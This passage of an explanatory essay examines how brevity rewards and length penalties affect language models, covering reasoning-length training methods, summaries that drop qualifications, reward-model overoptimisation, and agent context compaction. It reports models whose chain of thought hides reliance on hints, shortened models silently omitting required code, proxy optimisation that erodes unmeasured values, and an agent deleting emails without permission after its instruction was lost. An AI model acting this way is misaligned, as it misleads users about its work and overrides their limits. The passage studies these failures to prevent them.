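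A third version, LASER-DE, reverses the length preference among wrong answers. It gives the bonus to those that exceed the target, to encourage the model to keep looking for a solution. In an all-wrong group with a target of 250 tokens, the 300-token and 400-token answers would have advantages of +1 and the shorter ones −1.

The table gives results for the small model. Average accuracy and length cover four mathematics tests.

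| Training | MATH500 | AIME | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 28.9% | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Cut-off at 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| Penalty relative to other right answers, α = 0.2 | 78.1% | 28.1% | 54.7% | 3,085 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 3,636 |
| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 84.2% | 34.2% | 60.3% | 3,520 |
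| LASER-DE, minimum target 4,096 | 83.5% | 35.0% | 59.5% | 3,577 |

All three versions of LASER cut the average length by about two-thirds and still raised average accuracy. Adapting the length target to difficulty helped, mostly on AIME. Rewarding long wrong answers, as LASER-DE does, made no consistent difference. LASER-DE did slightly better than LASER-D with lower minimum targets but slightly worse with the one used here, and it was 1.4 points behind with a 7-billion-parameter model. It may be enough to stop rewarding short wrong answers, without also rewarding long ones.

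Even small changes to such formulas can have large effects. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose and test training algorithms. One of their methods penalises correct answers that are longer than the average correct answer, but gives no bonus to shorter ones. It adds this penalty after scaling the usual advantage for accuracy, so dividing by the standard deviation can't inflate the penalty. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points and answers were 15% shorter. A similar method also gave a bonus to correct answers below the average length, with a weight that shrank on hard problems. Its average accuracy was 20 points lower, and its answers became a third longer. The methods differ in other ways too, so the bonus may not have caused the failure, but the second formula looks reasonable and a developer might well have tried it.

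### Ranking by correctness, length and quality

Niu and colleagues replace the sizes of rewards with ranks. They sort the answers in a group by correctness, then by length in coarse bins, and then by a reward model's ranking. With bins of 250 tokens, correct answers of 100 and 200 tokens tie on length, so the reward model's ranking breaks the tie. Both rank above correct answers of 300 and 400 tokens.

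All wrong answers share one bin, whatever their length. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model is therefore trained to favour the attempts that the reward model scored highest, rather than the shortest. This makes use of groups that provide no training signal in ordinary GRPO, but what the model learns from them then depends on the reward model's scores, including any errors.

The ranks then become rewards. In one version, an answer with rank i in a group of n receives

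$$s_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{n}{i} - 1\right)$$

where the tanh function keeps the added term below τ. If all four answers are right, τ cancels out just as λ did, and the advantages are about +1.23, +0.63, −0.51 and −1.35. The answer in last place is right, yet training would discourage it strongly. Niu and colleagues therefore put a lower limit on the advantage of right answers and an upper limit on that of wrong ones. None of the other penalties described here has this safeguard, which acts directly on the all-right groups.

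On mathematics and logic problems, models trained with length bins had high accuracy and wrote fewer tokens than models trained with the four other methods compared. Those four methods, including ordinary GRPO, are general training algorithms rather than methods for shortening answers, so the comparison can't show whether length bins work better than a neutral band or a target length.

### The argument that the optimiser is to blame

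Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the design of the penalty matters much less than the training algorithm around it. They used the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to answers longer than 4,000 tokens, and identified three faults in how others had trained with it.

In group scoring, a length cut-off makes rewards noisier, because a good answer that runs slightly over the limit scores zero. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation then distorts the advantages. One remedy is to keep subtracting the group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

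Second, the outputs lose variety during training. GRPO caps how far one update can change a token's probability, and a token that hits the cap has no further influence on that update. Only about 1% of tokens hit the cap, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the cap on probability increases preserved variety.

The third fault is that in some groups every answer has the same reward. At the start, all 16 answers scored zero in nearly half of the groups, mostly because they were all too long. Later, all the answers were right in about 40% of groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues discard both kinds of group and draw new problems until the batch is full. They argue that easy problems otherwise make the model settle on answers that are too short. This explanation is incomplete, because answers with equal rewards have an advantage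 of zero and can't directly favour any kind of answer. They could still have an indirect effect by leaving fewer problems to learn from.

They tested two starting models on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Length before | Length after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10,499 | 2,466 (−77%) | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 7,747 | 2,405 (−69%) | 55.4% | 55.6% |

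Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks for both models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had trained the same small model on the same problems with a cut-off at 4,096 tokens, and its AIME score fell to 19.2%. The two results were 15 points apart, although the penalties were nearly the same. The three repairs may not explain the whole gap, because the teams also used different batch sizes and numbers of answers per problem. But the penalty can't explain it, so it makes sense to check the optimiser before blaming a loss of accuracy on the penalty alone.

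The argument conflicts less with the group-scoring calculation than it may seem to, because two of the three repairs change the step that turns a small penalty into a large advantage. If the rewards in a batch had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the penalty were 0.0001 per token, the 100-token wrong answer from the earlier example would have an advantage of +0.04 instead of +1.34. In the two-style example, subtracting the average without dividing by the group's standard deviation would keep the careful style ahead unless the penalty on its right answers exceeded about 16% of the reward for being right.

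But changing the scoring is not enough by itself. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards brevity only in correct answers and subtracts the group's average without dividing. When Liu, Dong and colleagues evaluated its published models, the larger one scored 5.2 points lower on AIME than its starting model, and the smaller one scored 8.8 points lower. The method also rewards removing redundant reasoning, and its models were trained on different data. Either difference could have contributed to the lower scores.

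A cut-off is also a weak test of the claim that penalty design hardly matters. If four answers are all under the limit and are all right or all wrong, they earn the same reward, so training on them does not favour shorter answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried three other penalties with their training recipe, including the one from LASER. These changed the model's balance of length and accuracy but did not produce a clearly better trade-off. All of them are built around a target length. Whether the recipe would also prevent a collapse under a charge on every token, as in *Selective Latent Thinking*, remains untested.

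The recipe did not always preserve accuracy either. With an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, it cut the average length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that are too easy for such a capable model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, multiplied by 0.7, to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and answers averaged 3,237 tokens, 46% fewer than the original model's.

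## What is lost when both measures are satisfied

A summary can be short, answer every question in the test and still mislead its reader. Suppose a news article begins, "The council voted 5–4 to close two libraries on 1 July to help cover a $12 million deficit." The next sentence adds that the closures will go ahead only if voters reject a property tax increase in June. To test a summary, a judge asks who voted, what the result was, what will close, when, and how large the deficit is.

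| Summary | Words | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The article's first sentence | 18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same sentence plus "if voters reject a property tax increase in June" | 27 | 5 of 5 |

Every composite rule compared so far prefers the first summary, because the two have the same information score and the first is shorter. An entailment check would pass it too, since the sentence comes straight from the article. But someone who reads only this summary will think the closures are settled, when in fact the June vote will decide them.

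Adding a sixth question, about the condition, would help only under some rules. Under Anyscale's rule, the shorter summary would still win, because its five right answers out of six would be above the cap of three. Under a weighted sum, the summary that keeps the condition would score higher if the penalty per word were less than a ninth of the reward for a right answer.

Summaries can easily lose conditions, warnings and expressions of doubt in this way, because these change how a reader should take a fact without looking like facts. Anyscale told its question-writing model to avoid minor details, and the model could easily mistake a condition in the second sentence for one. Summaries can also lose readable sentences, as the telegraphic ones did, because a judge can find the answers in fragments.

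### Qualifications in summaries of science

Language models often drop qualifications even when nobody asks them to be brief. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They called a conclusion generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a result as true of a whole category, without saying how many or which members it applied to
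- put the result in the present tense, when the past tense would have limited it to the people studied
- recommended an action.

They then looked for such conclusions in the summaries and the originals. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with a generalised conclusion. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

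| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

One of the originals concerned dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It concluded in 43 words that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without other treatments, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 reduced this to 18 words, calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. Both versions would get full marks on a test that checked for the drug, the patients, the disease and the benefit, and the shorter one would then score higher under any of the composite rules. A doctor reading the shorter version would not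 learn the doses, the length of the study or that the comparison was with a placebo.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are less serious. One summary, for example, changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a finding about coffee and heartbeats, which many readers would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether claims went beyond the original, not whether the broader claims were justified. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that broad claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently.

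The study provides little evidence about the effect of asking for brevity, because no prompt set a length. It does suggest that summaries needn't lose their qualifications. For 100 of the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by experts, published in *NEJM Journal Watch* for an expert audience. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, but the odds of such conclusions were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. A developer who rewards shortness therefore gives models that already tend to drop qualifications a further incentive to do so.

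### Instructions to be brief

An instruction to be brief can reveal what a particular model leaves out when it writes less, but not what a model would learn from thousands of rounds of reward, because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) measured how instructions to be brief affect a model's resistance to false information, as part of *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the company Giskard. They wrote 876 questions from satirical sources in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy. Some prompts were neutral and others included a request for a short answer. Of the 17 models, 11 did significantly worse when asked to be brief, and the largest drop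 was 20%.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to the space a rebuttal needs. A model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right information, which is hard to do in a few words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also accepted answers that merely denied knowing of the event, so a seven-word reply such as "I'm not aware of any such plan" would have passed.

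The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In English, three of the four brief prompts told the model it "must answer" the question, but only one of the four neutral prompts did. A model that takes this literally may name a country instead of objecting to the question. The number of answers per model also suggests that each question came with only one kind of prompt. If the questions with brief prompts happened to be harder, that would have lowered many models' scores at once, so the 11 significant results are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones would be.

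The finding also covers only questions designed to mislead. Le Jeune and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on ordinary factual questions, but report no comparable drop. They tested no reasoning models, which might detect a false premise before writing a short answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) did include reasoning models, and found them no better than others at resisting false premises hidden in a question. It reports no new test of brevity instructions, so it does not show how much such instructions affect newer models.

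The instruction that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code in April 2026 set word limits for final responses and for the text between tool calls, but only the limit for final responses had an exception for tasks that needed more detail. The text between tool calls lets the user follow what the model is doing. It also stays in the conversation, where the model can use it in later steps. A short note might satisfy the user but omit something the model needs later.

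Anthropic doesn't say whether this caused the drop in quality, but another fault it reported shows how much a model can depend on its own earlier text. A bug kept deleting the model's previous reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The model could still see its past actions but fewer and fewer of its reasons for them, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

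The evidence against the instruction itself is fairly modest. Anthropic found the 3% drop by removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and it appeared in only one test, though for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the instruction alone may not have caused everything users noticed.

### Reasoning shortened by training

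Training with a length penalty could do more lasting damage, particularly to the chain of thought. Developers read it to find out why a model gave an answer, and they might catch the model cheating or relying on a bad source. If a right answer earns the same reward with or without an honest explanation, a length penalty would seem to favour leaving the explanation out.

Two researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 looking for losses of this kind. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, on 2,400 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. They also tested 7-billion-parameter models that another team had already trained with a length penalty. In their own runs a wrong answer earned nothing, and a right answer of ℓ tokens earned

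$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{\ell - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers to the same problem, and σ is the logistic function. They mostly used an α of 0.4. A right answer of average length then earned 0.8, and even a very long one earned more than 0.6.

Qwen3-4B's outputs shrank to as little as 15% of their original length without collapse. This may be partly because the researchers did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. For four correct answers of 100 to 400 tokens, the advantages in their method range from +0.16 to −0.16, whereas dividing would give a range of +1.34 to −1.34. Accuracy on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 held up, but the model attempted each problem only once at each stage. The standard error is therefore about nine percentage points, so this check could have missed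 a moderate loss. The researchers also found it hard to shorten the reasoning further without damaging the model's abilities.

#### The hint test

To test whether the reasoning was honest, the researchers gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, first without a hint and then with one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a language model judged whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason. Faithfulness here means the share of switched answers whose chain of thought did so, not the faithfulness of a summary to its source.

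Faithfulness rose roughly linearly as the reasoning got shorter, in all three kinds of model. One possible explanation is that short chains were already more faithful before training and the penalty made them more common. The researchers tested this by combining the original model's faithfulness at each length with the trained model's lengths. For the most heavily penalised version of Qwen3-4B, this left 59% of the increase unexplained, and they found no convincing reason for the remainder.

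Each model also read its own reasoning and was asked whether the hint had influenced its answer, once directly and once in negated form, since models tend to favour either yes or no. The trained models reported this influence more often when the original reasoning had mentioned the hint. This was still true when they read the untrained model's reasoning.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* had reported the opposite, that a length penalty made reasoning less faithful. It searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and so counted any mention of the hint. When the two researchers used that method on the earlier team's models, they agreed with the original results in all but one case. When they used their own method, faithfulness rose in the same models.

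The two results are compatible. A model may mention the professor in its reasoning, promise to reason independently and then give the professor's answer. A word search counts this as faithful, although the explanation is misleading, so the stricter method is the better test of whether a model admits its reasons. But for someone who only wants to know that the prompt contained a hint, any mention of it is useful, and shorter reasoning may contain fewer mentions. The rates also changed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so neither result supports a general conclusion about length penalties.

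The test also doesn't measure whether people can follow the reasoning. A chain that reads "prof says B, so B" would count as faithful. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* found that its models reconsidered a step 6.4 times per answer on mathematics problems after training, down from 19.1. The paper also found that the word "wait", a common sign of rechecking, became rarer per token during training, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop. Much of the lost rechecking was probably padding, but some of it may have shown readers where the model was unsure.

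#### What the shortened models left out

The same two-week project found losses that the reward for right answers didn't prevent. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained one mistake. Before training it was right 94% of the time, usually by going through every word. After 100 steps with the length penalty it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. When told to work step by step, the model returned to the old method, so it had not lost the ability. The drop is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the test used a single text and 100 attempts per model.

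In another test, models had to turn one method into a separate function and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the model whose output had been shortened most wrote the new function correctly but often left out the methods after the one it had moved, none of which needed changing. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully. They concluded that the model was still doing the essential part of the task. That reading is generous, because the task required complete code, and a developer who replaced the old file with the output would lose working methods.

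The chain of thought gave no sign that the model would leave anything out. A model can therefore become more open about hints and still give no warning that its answer is incomplete.

The penalty also affected refusals. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, all three kinds of model gave curt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often. The overall refusal rate changed only slightly, so a test that records only whether a model refuses would show almost no difference. A user with a legitimate purpose, however, might have needed the explanation.

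The penalty did not seem to affect ordinary conversation. Qwen3-4B answered 100 requests from real users after training with the penalty and after training without it. A language model compared the two sets of answers, and the rates of invented facts, confusion, rude tone and missing or excessive information were very similar. Both versions had trained only on mathematics, though, where an answer rarely needs a warning or an expression of doubt. Lamparth and colleagues did find overconfident answers to open-ended questions after adding a length penalty to GRPO, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the training.

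### Whether a third measure would solve the problem

A developer can respond to each of these losses by measuring it. A question about the June vote would reveal the missing condition, and a program could check that every method is still in the code. This often works for that particular loss, as Liu and colleagues showed with their controls on coverage in hospital summaries.

But the argument from deletion still applies to everything the new measure doesn't cover. However many measures there are, cutting a word improves the total score if it lowers none of the information scores. Suppose an article contains ten qualifications that some reader will need, and the developer adds a check for five of them. A summary that keeps those five and drops the other five scores 100% on the new check. Summaries now lose fewer qualifications than before, but a perfect score gives the developer no reason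 to look for the missing five.

Drawing fresh questions for every article gives broader protection, because the model can't predict which facts will be tested. Suppose each word lowers the score by 0.03 of a right answer, as in the earlier example of a weighted sum. The nine-word condition about the vote then lowers it by 0.27, so keeping the condition raises the expected score only if the chance of a question about it is above 27%. The developer doesn't have to think of this particular condition, but whoever writes the questions has to ask about conditions fairly often. If their instructions discourage minor details, the chance of such a question may be close to zero.

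Further measures have their own errors and side effects. In the experiment by Roit and colleagues, rewarding entailment made summaries more accurate, partly by making them vaguer. Asking for accuracy can backfire. In the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have led to it, but haven't tested this.

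Some measures are more useful when they are kept out of the reward. The hint test, the spelling test and Anthropic's broader evaluations all measured losses that nobody was training or tuning the model to avoid, so a good score was harder to get by exploiting the test. Adding such a test to the reward protects against one more loss but makes the test less reliable as a warning. After its experience with Claude Code, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and introduce changes gradually when they might reduce the model's intelligence.

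A developer can also reduce the pressure to delete. If the reward treats all summaries of up to 50 words as equally short, the 18-word and 27-word summaries of the library story get the same length score, so the reward doesn't directly favour removing the condition. This makes texts somewhat longer but protects qualifications that nobody thought to measure. It protects them only partly, since training on length alone shrank Cao and Xie's summaries far below such a limit. The limit also doesn't reward the model for adding a qualification that it would have left out anyway.

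## What carries over to other tasks

### A model of incomplete objectives

Summaries lose the qualifications that nobody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of this for a person who wants several things and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The machine's objective, the proxy, depends on only some of these. The model rests on four assumptions:

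- The person's true utility U rises with every attribute.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.

If the machine raises the proxy as far as possible and the state settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources. Using them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be as high as possible.

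In a summary, the resource is words, and the attributes are the individual facts plus brevity, measured as the number of words left unused. If the reward includes only brevity, optimisation removes every fact and leaves an empty page. If the reward also includes the size of the deficit and the date of the council's vote, those two facts survive, but the condition about the tax vote is still lost. This is the argument from deletion in another form, and again the facts are at risk only once the padding is gone.

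Reaching the minimum isn't always a loss, because an attribute may be worth less than the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility ends up below any given level under two further conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state. Second, the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Summaries meet the second condition only in part. Coverage of a fact can't fall below zero, so when a summary leaves a fact out, the reader usually loses no more than the fact was worth. But if a summary reports a library closure without saying that it still depends on a vote, a reader who acts on it may be worse off than someone who read nothing.

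The main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
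|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the same proxy first raises utility and then lowers it. To find the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In this example, the sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers are right to put revenue and engagement in the proxy. Once all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1, any further gain in the proxy reduces total utility.

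One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, but this is hard when they are many and partly unknown. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Utility then rises at every step, provided that the machine changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, it could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

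For a summariser, the second remedy means training a little, asking readers what they miss most, and adding that to the questions. The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the current value of every attribute, including those outside the proxy, but no developer knows them all exactly. Perhaps for that reason, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises, which is a simpler precaution.

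### How far a learned measure can be trusted

The measures included in the content example's proxy are sound, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons is meant to capture everything people value and gets some of it wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures what happens as optimisation against such a reward model continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to provide the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against them using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

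The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain would fall to zero. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at about 37% of the corresponding distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

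Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

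The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Such training can therefore exploit errors other than a bias towards length. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

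A developer might hope to solve the problem with more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how little that buys. In their theoretical model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible average gain is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. To double the limit set by the data, the logarithm has to quadruple, which takes a developer from a thousand comparisons to trillions. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter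 model in place of human judges, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

A developer can therefore trust a learned measure of information content only up to a point, and more data moves that point slowly.

### Machine translation: a penalty for being too short

Researchers in machine translation met the problem decades ago. Their standard score, BLEU, is based on precision, counted over the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference. Precision alone favours short output, since a translation consisting of two safe words can be 100% precise. Recall would penalise omissions, but it is difficult to define when there are several references that word the same sentence differently. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, BP:

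$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here p_n is the precision for sequences of n words, c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. If the reference has 20 words, BP is 0.89 for a translation of 18 words, 0.37 for 10 words and about 0.0001 for two words. Translations that are too long need no separate penalty, because surplus words already lower precision.

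This product rule prevents nearly empty translations, but small changes can upset its balance. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) investigated why the tuning algorithm PRO kept producing translations that were slightly too short. PRO learns from pairs of translations of the same sentence, much as DPO learns from pairs of summaries. Many translated sentences share no four-word sequence with their reference, so their BLEU score is zero. PRO therefore used BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matches and the number of sequences before dividing.

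That repair favours short sentences. If two of four words match, precision rises from 50% to 60%, but if ten of 20 match, it rises only to 52%. The extra match also implies an extra word in the reference, yet BLEU+1 left the reference length in the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov and colleagues tried several corrections on two Arabic–English collections, NIST, which has four reference translations per sentence, and IWSLT, which has one. They also ran IWSLT with the tuning and test sets swapped. Output length is given relative to the reference on the tuning set, and BLEU is measured on the test set.

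| Score used for tuning | NIST length | NIST BLEU | IWSLT length | IWSLT BLEU | Swapped length | Swapped BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 48.45 | 0.958 | 26.34 | 0.952 | 26.45 |
| BLEU+1, one word added to the reference length | 0.988 | 48.65 | 0.987 | 26.38 | 0.991 | 27.10 |
| BLEU+1, with a bonus for exceeding the reference length | 0.992 | 48.81 | 1.024 | 25.63 | 1.033 | 26.40 |
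| BLEU over many sentences together | 1.000 | 48.59 | 1.000 | 26.20 | 1.000 | 26.74 |

Adding the missing word to the reference length brought the translations closer to the right length and raised BLEU on all three tests. The bonus for extra length overcorrected on IWSLT. When the team combined the bonus with two other changes that earlier researchers had recommended, PRO produced extremely long translations and lost seven BLEU points on NIST. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) likewise describe PRO as prone to output that is either too short or pathologically long.

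The bias towards short translations came more from the score, BLEU+1, than from the algorithm, PRO. Another algorithm, MIRA, normally produces translations of the right length, but when Nakov and colleagues used it with BLEU+1, its translations also became too short. On IWSLT the effect was much smaller than with PRO, so part of the bias seems to come from PRO itself.

In all these experiments, translations tuned with BLEU+1 were at most 5% too short. The brevity penalty was slightly miscalibrated but still worked, so the translation results are evidence only about small errors in a composite rule, not about collapse.

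### Genetic programming: size as a tie-breaker

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by testing a population of candidates, copying and recombining those with the best results, and repeating this for many generations. The programs tend to fill up with code that does nothing, known as bloat, so researchers add parsimony pressure, a preference for smaller programs. The documentation of the toolkit ECJ describes a linear form, in which a program's score is a weighted sum of its test results and its size.

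Suppose a program with 30 parts passes 12 of 20 tests, and another program, just the number 5, passes two. If each passed test adds one point and each part subtracts 0.4, the first program scores 12 − 12 = 0 and the second 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The second program therefore leaves more copies in the next generation. Once such one-part programs dominate, recombining them produces nothing that could pass more tests. A summariser trained with a moderate drift penalty keeps some of the reference model's behaviour, but a population of programs has no reference model to limit how far it changes.

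In *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure*, Luke and Panait (2002) looked for kinds of pressure that need no such weight. In the same year they proposed lexicographic parsimony pressure, which ranks programs in strict lexicographic order, by test results first and by size only to break ties. The program with 30 parts then beats the single number because its test results are better, and it would still win if it were larger.

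de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Lexi2*, combined this idea with lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test at a time, in random order, and keeps only the best at each test. If several programs are still equal at the end, Lexi2 picks the smallest. On four problems the programs became significantly smaller, and their test results never got worse. On two problems the results improved significantly.

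Strict order works better for programs than for summaries, partly because programs often have exactly the same test results, so size often decides between them. Removing dead code also leaves test results unchanged, whereas a summary without padding can only get shorter by losing content. And once a program passes every test, its results can't improve, so only its size can.

### Prompts and working notes

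An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The record of those steps can outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Most agent software then asks the model to summarise the record and replaces the record with the summary, which developers call context compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the model can't see whatever a compaction discards for the rest of the session. The studies described here shorten the record with a length limit and an instruction instead of a training reward, so their results may not apply to training.

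The largest single loss occurred when an agent shortened its notes on how to do its tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. Accuracy without any notes was 63.7%, so the shortened notes were worse than none. Zhang and colleagues chose this run to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens. They also cite work in which repeatedly optimising prompts for writing software tests kept producing nearly identical general instructions with no details about the software.

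#### Instructions that vanish

Other losses do not affect the task itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that limit how an agent may do its work in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30.

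The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unauthorised deletions in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 sessions, so being able to read the instruction didn't always prevent them. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions.

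Wang, Zhang and colleagues then inserted 15 such instructions into long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, the methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions. In one set of records, retention was about 90% when the record had 10,000 tokens, but it fell as the record grew to 100,000 tokens while the summaries stayed about the same length.

These figures probably overstate the loss in ordinary use. The team built each chat record by joining, on average, 128 separate conversations and usually placed the instruction in the first. A summariser could reasonably take it for something that no longer mattered. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real programming sessions, from which a language model extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. What they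 dropped depended strongly on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
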